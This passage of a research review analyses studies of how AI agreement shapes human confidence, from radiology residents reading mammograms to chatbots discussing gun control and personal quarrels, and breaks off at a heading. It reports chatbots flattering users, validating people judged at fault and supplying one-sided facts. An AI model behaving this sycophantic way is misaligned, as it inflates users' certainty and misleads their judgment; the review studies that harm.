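*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) studied ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging. They examined mammograms of 223 breasts and gave each breast a category on the standard BI-RADS scale, which ran here from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (highly suspicious). They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

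Four weeks later, they reassessed the same images with the output of a commercial AI system, which marked suspicious areas and gave a suspicion rating. They also saw the category and confidence rating they had given the first time.

The residents changed their classification in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, rising in 16.7% and falling in 2.6%.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
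|---|---|---|
| Readings with confidence of 4 or 5 | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| Exact match with the experts' category | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| Breasts the experts rated 4 or 5 that residents also rated 4 or 5 | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| Breasts the experts rated below 4 that residents also rated below 4 | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Two experienced radiologists supplied the reference categories, so these figures measure agreement with experts, not whether the patient had cancer. The exact match rate hardly improved, and the change was not significant. But this measure is strict, because it counts a disagreement between categories 1 and 2 as a miss even though it has little effect on treatment. At category 4, where doctors start to consider a biopsy, the residents recognised more suspicious cases without raising more false alarms, so some of their added confidence may have been justified.

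The study doesn't report changes in confidence separately for readings that matched the experts' and readings that didn't. Its figures imply that about half of the readings the residents left unchanged differed from the experts' category, usually by one step. The residents very likely became more confident in some of those readings too.

In 325 readings, the residents changed their confidence but not their classification. In 83.4% of these, they gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason, and in only 5.5% they said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that this may reflect passive reassurance. However, a resident who kept their classification had not put the AI above their own judgment, and the only remaining option on the form was "other/unclear", so someone who felt surer because the AI agreed had no option that really fitted.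 The AI had found nothing suspicious in 200 of the 325 readings, which fits the idea that many residents were simply reassured.

Because no group reread the images without the AI, the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of a second look, four more weeks of training or seeing the first answer again. A second look could well raise confidence by itself, as discussing a choice seems to do even when the other person disagrees. Seeing their first answers may also have made the residents less willing to change them, so residents using the AI might change more classifications if they couldn't see those answers.

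### A suggestion before the first decision

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), Leroy, Lee and colleagues tested software that suggests a conclusion before the clinician has reached one. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each reviewed four real case files and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the files, the software underlined behaviour that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion, so a clinician who agreed with it had not confirmed it independently.

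The clinicians were right in 57.1% of decisions with the software and 66.7% without it, a difference that was not significant. With the software, their accuracy was 62.5% when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when the suggestion was wrong. Even with correct suggestions, they were no more accurate than without the software, so the study gives little sign of a benefit.

Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it. Leroy and colleagues call the clinicians "significantly more confident" with the software, but the p-value was .058, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. Their test also appears to treat the 84 decisions as independent, although each clinician made four of them, which can make a difference look more reliable than it is.

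Confidence was about the same whether the software's suggestion was wrong (1.40) or right (1.31). But the clinicians made only ten decisions with a wrong suggestion. Trainees got all four of theirs wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of their six right. Trainees may find bad advice harder to resist, but one or two different answers would have changed this result considerably.

### A fictitious AI that helped

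The strongest case for benefit comes from an experiment that used a fictitious AI. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of children's eardrums. The options were a normal ear, an acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs again with probabilities that seemed to come from an AI. One of the researchers had made up these probabilities so that they pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for 3.

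Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, and average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale. The share of acute-infection diagnoses that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. This could matter for treatment, because doctors who diagnose acute infections too often also prescribe too many antibiotics.

Participants became more confident only when the AI's advice was correct. On the 18 photographs with correct advice, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% and confidence from 4.0 to 4.3. On the three with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25% while confidence stayed at 3.2. This is better than gaining confidence regardless of the advice, but participants should have lost some confidence as their accuracy fell. The three photographs were also harder even without the advice, which may explain the low confidence better than any suspicion of the AI.

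The most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs with wrong suggestions fell from 56% to 36%, although Hedman and colleagues write that these doctors were not misled. The paper's count of individual decisions also implies an overall accuracy of about 70% with the advice, not 75%, and the discrepancy comes entirely from photographs where the advice was right. Accuracy improved by either figure, but part of the gain could come from seeing the photographs twice.

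### Testing agreement by itself

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) controlled when the AI agreed with participants to isolate the effect of agreement. In each of eight cases, 81 laypeople read a description of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then gave a scripted recommendation, which confirmed each participant's diagnosis in four randomly selected cases and contradicted it in the other four.

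After the system confirmed their diagnosis, participants' average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42, and they changed the diagnosis in 1.2% of cases. After it contradicted them, their confidence fell from 4.42 to 4.34, and they changed the diagnosis in 45.7% of cases. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

Since the voice was equally likely to confirm any diagnosis, its agreement provided no evidence that a diagnosis was correct (a likelihood ratio of 1). Participants couldn't have known this, and their confidence rose by almost one point. The voice also gave two or three sentences linking its recommendation to the symptoms, so part of the rise may be due to hearing a supporting argument. Nobody scored the diagnoses as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show what happens when the AI confirms a mistake.

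Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the fact that agreement raised confidence far more than disagreement lowered it as confirmation bias. But an unbiased person could show the same pattern. Suppose someone choosing among three diagnoses gives their first choice a 50% chance and the others 25% each, and believes that the AI is right 70% of the time and equally likely to make either mistake. By Bayes' rule, they should be 82% confident if the AI agrees. If it names another diagnosis, they should switch to that one and be 61% confident in it, which is still higher than their original 50%.

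Better evidence of bias comes from the 176 cases in which people kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points. Even this is not conclusive, since these people may have trusted the AI least.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images for which the correct answers were known. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model. The researchers were looking for "false confirmation", where an AI's error reinforces a similar human one. They examined cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points off.

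Specialists' confidence in their final estimate averaged 3.87 out of 5 when the AI's estimate was wrong in the same direction as their own and within 15 points of it, compared with 3.24 when the AI's estimate was further away. They also seemed to give the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own.

This result fits false confirmation but doesn't establish it. The researchers did not test the difference in confidence statistically or adjust it for how sure the specialists had been two weeks earlier. People and software may agree more often on images that look clear, and the specialists may already have been surer of those. The researchers also filtered the close cases more strictly than the distant ones, so the two sets differ in more than agreement. A better test would confirm first answers at random, whether right or wrong, and then score the final answers.

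### Errors that agreement hides

Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which doctors used an AI to help judge the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of the errors in the study. The proportion was lower in the melanoma experiment. About 8 of the 26 errors that remained per 100 images had been made by both the dermatologist and the classifier from the start.

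In the eardrum experiment, the participant and the fictitious AI were both wrong in 455 cases, and the participant's final answer was still wrong in 411 of them. But there were three possible diagnoses, and in some of these cases the participant and the AI had chosen different wrong ones.

When a doctor and a classifier disagree, the doctor knows to look again. If the dermatologists had ordered a perfect test for every image on which they and the classifier disagreed, they would have tested 37 of every 100 images and reached 92% accuracy. The 8 remaining errors would all be on images where both had agreed, and the dermatologists would be fairly confident in those diagnoses. To find these errors, they would also have to test the other 63 images, only about one in eight of which was misdiagnosed. They would probably find the errors sooner by starting with the images on which the classifier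 had a low score.

A cancer that both the doctor and the software miss is hard to find. In the mammogram study, the AI reported no findings in 1,460 of the 2,230 readings, and its report would not distinguish a missed cancer from a healthy breast. If the experts had missed the cancer too, the study would have counted the residents' failure to find it as a correct reading.

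## Political and policy discussions: results that disagree

No test can show whether someone was right to become more certain that their country needs stricter gun laws, whereas a biopsy can check a dermatologist's diagnosis of a mole. Two research teams have had people discuss contested issues with chatbots instructed to agree with them or challenge them. One team found that agreement made people more certain and more extreme, while the other found no significant difference in people's average confidence between a flattering chatbot and a blunt one.

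### Gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers divided them into four groups, each with a different version of the chatbot:

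- The sycophantic version had instructions to validate and affirm the person's view on gun control.
- The disagreeable version had instructions to question that view and open the person up to other perspectives.
- The default version discussed gun control without special instructions.
- The control version talked about owning dogs and cats.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of their attitude. Attitude extremity is how far an opinion lies from neutral, so it increases when a supporter becomes a strong supporter or an opponent becomes a strong opponent. Certainty is separate, since someone can be quite sure of a moderate position. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

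Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes effect sizes from the preprint. The sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are small; on a scale from 0 to 100, a certainty of 70 would rise to about 74. But the shifts followed a single brief conversation, and a few people may have moved much more than the average.

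Accounts of the disagreeable chatbot's effects conflict. According to the abstract of the preprint's first version, the chatbot reduced both extremity and certainty. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that it reduced neither compared with the control group. Futurism also quotes a conclusion worded differently from the one in that abstract, so the article may describe a later version. If it does, the evidence that disagreement makes people less certain became weaker in the revision, and it is safer to treat that effect as unproven. Both accounts report that the sycophantic chatbot increased extremity and certainty.

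The default chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Iyer's conclusion that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic one doesn't follow, because a chatbot can lean towards the user and still have too little effect on opinions for an experiment of this size to detect. People in the sycophantic group talked about gun control and people in the control group talked about pets, so some of the difference between them could have come simply from discussing the issue. But the default group also discussed gun control, without a significant rise in extremity, so discussion alone probably doesn't explain the difference in extremity.

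### Separating facts from validation

A sycophantic chatbot usually makes people feel that they are right and also gives them facts for their side. In the number puzzle, the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise, but the experiment couldn't properly separate their effects. Rathje and colleagues tried to separate these effects more directly in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Google's Gemini).

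The researchers split the sycophantic condition in two. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their view and gave supporting facts, and others to one that validated it without facts. The researchers split the disagreeable condition the same way, with a chatbot that raised factual objections and one that only disagreed. There was no default chatbot this time.

The sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but not when neither did. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts caused the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation made the conversation enjoyable.

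This fits Koriat and colleagues' finding that people's confidence barely changed when they wrote supporting reasons themselves, since a chatbot can supply facts they have never heard. It could truthfully tell a supporter of gun control that American states with stricter gun laws tend to have lower rates of gun death, and tell an opponent that New Hampshire has loose gun laws and one of the country's lowest murder rates. Both would come away better informed and more certain of their opposing views.

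The comparison is between supporting and opposing facts, so the gap could arise because supporting facts made people more extreme, because opposing facts made them less extreme, or both. If Futurism is right that disagreement had no effect compared with the control group, supporting facts caused most of the gap. Finding no gap when no facts were given also doesn't prove that validation has no effect, since each group probably had only about 240 people and the effects in these experiments are small.

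The chatbot's facts also always supported the same side as its tone. Nobody talked to a warm, validating chatbot that gave facts on both sides, so the experiment can't show whether validation is harmless when paired with balanced evidence. If it is, that would be good news for developers, because the validation people enjoy would not be what changes their opinions.

### Who seems biased, and who seems clever

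Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Futurism reports that even among chatbots that gave facts, people rated the sycophantic one as less biased than the disagreeable one, though both selected facts based on what the person believed.

This misjudgment may explain why the selected facts worked. People will discount what a chatbot tells them if they think it is taking their side, but will take its facts as a fair sample if they think it is neutral. The user in Batista and Griffiths' model goes wrong by treating the chatbot's facts as a fair sample.

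People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves as more intelligent, moral, empathic, informed, kind and insightful, while those who talked to a disagreeable one rated themselves lower on these traits. These ratings are stronger evidence of overconfidence than the political ones. People already tend to rate themselves above average on desirable traits, though most members of a representative group can't be much above average. A short conversation about abortion is also unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent or kinder, so a further rise probably made the group's ratings less accurate. "Informed" may be an exception, since some of these people had just learned several facts.

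### Four versions of one model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The *objective* version was told to judge claims on their merits, push back directly on mistakes and keep its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The *soft-sycophantic* version was told to begin with agreement and raise any concerns gently. The *hard-sycophantic* version was told never to say that the user was wrong. The *baseline* version had no added instructions.

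The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, a user states a view and the model chooses between two answers, so a model unaffected by the user's view should match it about 50% of the time. The objective version agreed with the user 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5%. In another test, the model answered factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers right and the default with 59.6%. On a general-knowledge test without this pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54.3%, so the instructions changed how easily the model gave in without changing its general knowledge.

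Then 200 Americans each discussed three proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stronger content moderation by social media companies, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated their opinion and their confidence in it on five-point scales before and after each discussion. The discussions lasted 3.4 exchanges on average.

Confidence rose by 0.382 points on average, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions (p = .298). The table shows other results from the discussions next to each version's accuracy under pressure.

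| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People changed their opinions at about the same rate with every version. With the default version, about three-quarters of those changes moved people further from neutral, compared with about half with the objective version. These are raw percentages, so they are only weak evidence that the objective version entrenched people less.

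The last column shows the clearest sign of an effect on confidence. The odds that a discussion would lower someone's confidence were about 1 to 6 with the objective version and 1 to 27 with the default. After adjusting for topic and for people's starting opinion, confidence and familiarity with the topic, Naveed and Fain put the ratio of these odds at 5.10 (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 13.56). The interval is wide because confidence rarely fell. If the groups were about the same size, it fell roughly 20 times with the objective version and 5 times with the default. A test of whether the four versions differed at all just missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = .056).

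The four figures also don't consistently rise or fall with how much each version agreed. If agreement protects people's confidence, the hard-sycophantic version should have produced the fewest falls in confidence, but it produced more than twice as many as the default. Perhaps some people become suspicious of a chatbot that accepts everything they say. The default's figure may also have been unusually low by chance, which would make the objective version seem to lower confidence more than it does.

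The objective version also moved people towards disagreeing with the proposals, by 0.36 points more on the five-point scale than the default did. All three statements proposed a change, and an assistant that looks for problems will find some in any proposal. It would therefore move supporters towards neutral and make opponents more opposed, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that people moved away from their original views.

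### Accuracy and approval

Participants liked the objective version least, although it best resisted pressure to give wrong answers. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap. On five-point scales, participants gave the objective version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. They also found the objective version less respectful than any of the other three.

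The gap does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The researchers measured accuracy on factual questions with a simulated user, while the ratings came from people discussing policies, where there was no answer key to reveal the chatbot's factual mistakes. The objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its replies short, so people may have disliked its manner more than its independence. Rathje and colleagues' finding that validation drives enjoyment makes that plausible.

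Neither sycophantic version received significantly better ratings than the default. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people considered a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was more sycophantic than the default. Studies that report a strong preference for sycophancy often compare it with a chatbot that challenges people, as Rathje and colleagues did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted advice about their own conflicts more when it affirmed them than when it did not. Users seem to dislike being challenged, but they don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary assistants already provide. A developer who followed user ratings would therefore have little reason to make an assistant more flattering, and some reason not to make it more candid.

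The other half of Naveed and Fain's study used a task that could be scored. Another 198 people drafted two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, which were instructed not to write the email for them. A language model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback.

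The emails improved by 0.30 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions (p = .959), even though people who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups. Unlike in the debugging experiment, agreement did no measurable harm, probably because the emails were easy to write. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and someone writing a complaint about headphones has few chances to form a mistaken theory that ruins the email. Participants did not rate their confidence in the emails, so the study can't show whether flattered writers overestimated their quality.

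### Why both results could hold

The most important difference is what each team compared. Rathje and colleagues compared people who discussed politics with people who talked about pets, while everyone in Naveed and Fain's study discussed the policies. Naveed and Fain also required everyone to argue, using software that rejected any message that didn't add something, such as a reason or a question, beyond agreeing or disagreeing. If building a case raises confidence, as Heath and Gonzalez proposed, this requirement could have raised it in all four groups and made differences between the chatbots harder to see.

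The default version was also a poor substitute for a neutral assistant. It agreed with users far more often than the objective version did, and it responded to their feelings about a piece of work as strongly as the sycophantic versions. When the simulated user said "I really like" a text, the default's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, versus 90.4% for the hard-sycophantic version. Instructions to flatter therefore changed some of the assistant's behaviour less than the label "sycophantic" implies.

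Naveed and Fain's sample, about 50 people per version, may also have been too small to detect the effect found in the earlier experiments. That effect, 4.04 points on a 100-point scale, corresponds to about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, which spans four steps. Their estimate of how much further the objective version moved opinions has a margin of error of 0.2 points either way. If their confidence ratings were about as noisy, they could easily have missed a difference of 0.16 points. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, but it does count against a much larger effect, such as half a point or more.

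The opposing chatbots also differed. The disagreeable one was meant to question whatever the person believed, while the objective one could agree when it judged the person to be right, so it probably challenged people less often. Rathje and colleagues traced the rise in extremity and certainty to supporting facts, but the hard-sycophantic chatbot had general instructions to agree and find reasons why the user might be right, which it could follow with warm remarks and few facts.

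The topics may have affected the results, but it's hard to say in which direction. Americans have usually heard a lot about abortion and gun control, and many have strong views that might be hard for a chatbot to change. They may have thought less about a four-day week, so almost any conversation would give them something new to say in favour of their position, whether or not the chatbot agreed.

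Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment helps make up for the missing comparison group. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included support for public policies, investments and gifts to strangers. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to a default chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or no chatbot. The default was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect, but it did not push the two sides significantly further apart than they were with no chat.

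A chatbot that gives 63% more arguments for the user's view than against it still gives about 38% of its arguments to the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that these neglected points, along with useful information, outweighed the flattery. This could explain why a chatbot that supplied only supporting facts significantly affected extremity in the gun-control experiment, while the default chatbot did not. The label "sycophantic" can also be misleading, because it is used both for chatbots that lean towards the user and for chatbots that leave out the other side.

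### When more certainty is a mistake

None of these political results shows directly that people became worse calibrated. Someone who reads several true and relevant facts may have good reason to be more certain. Political opinions also depend partly on values, such as how to weigh a gun owner's liberty against other people's safety, and no outcome can prove that weighting wrong. Greater certainty can also come with greater accuracy, as it did in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. Their default chatbot raised people's confidence that they had chosen well by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer and 0.12 on tasks without one. Accuracy on the tasks with a right answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. We can't tell from these units whether confidence rose by the right amount, but at least some of the increase may have been justified.

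Researchers could test whether added certainty is a mistake by asking about a factual claim within the dispute, such as whether a particular gun law would reduce deaths within five years. Suppose 50 people say yes and 50 say no. Half of them are right, whichever answer is correct. If a sycophantic chatbot raises everyone's confidence from 70% to 74%, the group's overconfidence rises from 20 points to 24.

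This test works only because the two sides are equal. If 75 people say yes and 25 say no, the same rise in confidence is an improvement if the law works, because 75% of the group is right and its members were slightly underconfident. If the law fails, only 25% are right and their overconfidence grows from 45 points to 49. Rathje and colleagues kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly equal, so their samples would have suited this test. But they asked people how certain they were of their attitudes, and a supporter and an opponent of gun control can both be certain of what they want without either making a factual error.

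Researchers could also test people on known facts, such as how the murder rate has changed over ten years, to see whether one-sided conversations make their answers more confident without making them more accurate. Or they could tell people afterwards that the chatbot had chosen its facts to suit them, show them the facts it left out, and measure their certainty again. If their certainty fell back, they would be treating the earlier rise as unjustified. If it didn't, that would not prove the rise was justified, because a similar disclosure in the calorie experiments did not stop people from becoming more confident.

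## Personal conflicts: being told one was in the right

A family quarrel has no correct answer to check against either, but outsiders can judge who was at fault. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and others judge whether they were in the wrong. In a paper published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues used these verdicts to measure how often chatbots side with people the forum has judged to be at fault. They then tested how a chatbot's support affects people's view of a conflict. *Science* issued a correction on 10 April, and this report quotes figures from the original version.

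### How often models took the user's side

The researchers tested 11 models in 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Their main measure, the endorsement rate, is the share of replies that approve of what the user did, counting only replies that clearly approve or disapprove. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the human answers, mostly popular Reddit comments, had an endorsement rate of 39%. The models averaged 87%, ranging from 77% to 94%.

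The paper says models affirm users 49% more often than people do (48% on the advice requests alone), but this figure is a gap in percentage points. The models' endorsement rate was roughly 87% and the human rate roughly 39%, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took the figure to mean that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a person to affirm someone, which would put the models at only 58%.

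The endorsement rate excludes most replies because they neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives the counts needed to include them.

| Replies to advice requests | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly approved | 12% | 25% |
| Clearly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 68% | 72% |

The models approved about twice as often as people did and disapproved about one-sixth as often. The difference therefore comes at least as much from less criticism as from more approval.

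The second test used 2,000 forum posts whose top comment had found the poster in the wrong. The models had to give only a verdict, and on average they cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers selected only posts with a guilty verdict. A model that guessed at random would also clear about half the posters. To tell leniency from poor judgment, we would need to know how often the models clear posters whom the forum also cleared.

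Even if the models cleared all of those authors, a model's "not in the wrong" would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2 (1 / 0.51). If we take the forum's verdicts as correct, someone who was 60% sure they were in the right should become about 75% sure after hearing it.

The third test used 6,560 statements that mentioned potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when one had sent documents. The average endorsement rate was 47%, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model. There were no human replies for comparison.

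In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments had shown a causal effect but questioned their method and interpretation. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that the human baseline of highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people are also likely to flatter each other. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the AI's role, since people expect different things from an adviser and an editor. They wrote that they had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as a neutral outsider, and that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether people close to the user would differ more or less from the models.

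Meng's objection limits the claim about "people" to strangers. A loyal friend might well approve as often as a chatbot does, but that would not make the chatbot's approval better evidence.

### Imagined quarrels and real ones

In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four forum posts. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a 15-year-old girl tells her mother, in front of relatives, that her aunt was the one who raised her. The forum's users had judged all four authors to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had cleared them.

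Some participants read an affirming reply from GPT-4o, and others read a critical one that GPT-4o wrote using a human commenter's arguments. The affirming reply told the man he had handled the announcement as cautiously as possible, while the critical one called his actions "poorly thought out".

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers looked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, such as a quarrel over not inviting a sibling to a party. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Given the same conversations, ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the affirming version's than to the critical one's.

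Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right their behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The average of these three ratings measured their willingness to make amends. The group averages in the table are approximate because they were calculated from other figures in the paper and its preprint.

| Experiment | Being right, criticised vs affirmed | Coefficient (95% interval) | Making amends, criticised vs affirmed | Coefficient (95% interval) |
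|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, tone varied (804 people) | 3.3 vs 5.3 (+62%) | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 5.2 vs 3.8 (−28%) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined, source varied (801 people) | 3.6 vs 5.1 (+43%) | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 4.9 vs 3.9 (−21%) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict (800 people) | 4.1 vs 5.1 (+25%) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | 4.7 vs 4.2 (−10%) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The regression coefficients estimate the gap between the groups in points on the seven-point scale. They are easier to interpret than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. A two-point gap is a third of the scale's range, which is large for the effect of a single reply. The gap was half that size when people discussed their own conflicts.

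The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Writing a letter is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody was going to receive the letters.

### Tone, source and apparent objectivity

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, which were either neutral and machine-like or warm and informal, like a message from a close friend. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, and it did not change the effect of affirmation. A developer could therefore make a chatbot sound colder without making its approval less persuasive. But the experiment didn't test replies that sympathised with the user's feelings without approving of what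 they did. Such replies might address Meng's worry that reducing sycophancy would make AI seem less empathetic.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants who were told it was a person rated the writer 1.09 points higher on moral trust and the reply 0.64 points higher on quality. But the label did not significantly change how much affirmation affected participants' judgment of the conflict. An explicit warning may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which some of the 2,800 participants saw a warning about sycophancy above the chat.

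Affirmation had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, both on how right they felt (interaction coefficient 0.72) and on their willingness to make amends (−0.52). People may give more weight to agreement when they think it comes from a neutral judge. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity instead of assigning it at random, so people could also have seen the adviser as objective because its reply had convinced them.

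People do not seem good at telling which adviser is objective. In the experiment with real conflicts, 7% of those who talked to the affirming chatbot mentioned its objectivity or lack of bias in their written comments, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one. Rathje and colleagues' participants likewise saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. The wording of the replies may be part of the reason. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model never said that the user was right, but it conveyed approval by calling the behavior "unconventional" and attributing it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

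### The other person's side

Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirmation works partly by keeping attention on the user. In the conversations about real conflicts, the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the critical one did, and it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. These replies were one-sided, like the facts in the gun-control experiment, and a user who hears only about their own good intentions has little reason to apologise.

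The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not separately vary whether the chatbot discussed the other person. A chatbot told to condemn the user will naturally talk about the person the user hurt, so the difference could be a side effect of the verdict rather than what persuaded people. Mentioning the other person may also not be enough. The affirming reply about the pregnancy acknowledged that the sister-in-law's distress was normal but treated it as unfortunate, not as a reason to have waited. A better test would give everyone the same approving verdict and explain the other person's view to only half of them.

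### Affirmation or criticism?

The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply, and participants rated their behaviour only afterwards. The gap therefore combines any rise caused by affirmation with any fall caused by criticism. If people with real conflicts would have rated themselves 4.3 without a chatbot, affirmation added about 0.8 points and criticism took away 0.2. If they would have rated themselves 4.9, those amounts are reversed. Many people probably start out thinking they were mostly in the right, which would make criticism responsible for more of the gap, but the experiments didn't measure participants' initial views.

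The affirmed groups averaged about the same in all three experiments (5.3, 5.1 and 5.1), while the criticised groups ranged from 3.3 to 4.1. The gap was smaller for real conflicts mainly because criticism left people with a better opinion of their own behaviour than in imagined ones. This could be because they knew facts that the chatbot lacked, or because they were defending themselves rather than a stranger.

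Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. If so, a neutral chatbot might leave people almost as convinced as an affirming one does, and most of the gap would come from criticism. Ordinary assistants would still be harmful, but mainly because users never hear criticism from them. The results for the advice requests fit this explanation, since the models hardly ever expressed disapproval.

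Other researchers have included the missing comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had a condition without a chat, but its decisions were not about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming AI with one told to stay impartial and present several perspectives, and two of its studies add an AI that challenges the user. Repeating the experiment on real conflicts with these three AIs and a group that uses no chatbot would show the effect of each kind of reply.

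The same limitation applies to users' opinions of the chatbots. Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6–9% more, and were 13% more willing to use the same adviser again. But the alternative was being told that they had behaved unacceptably, so these ratings don't show that people prefer approval to a fair account of both sides.

### Did people become less accurate?

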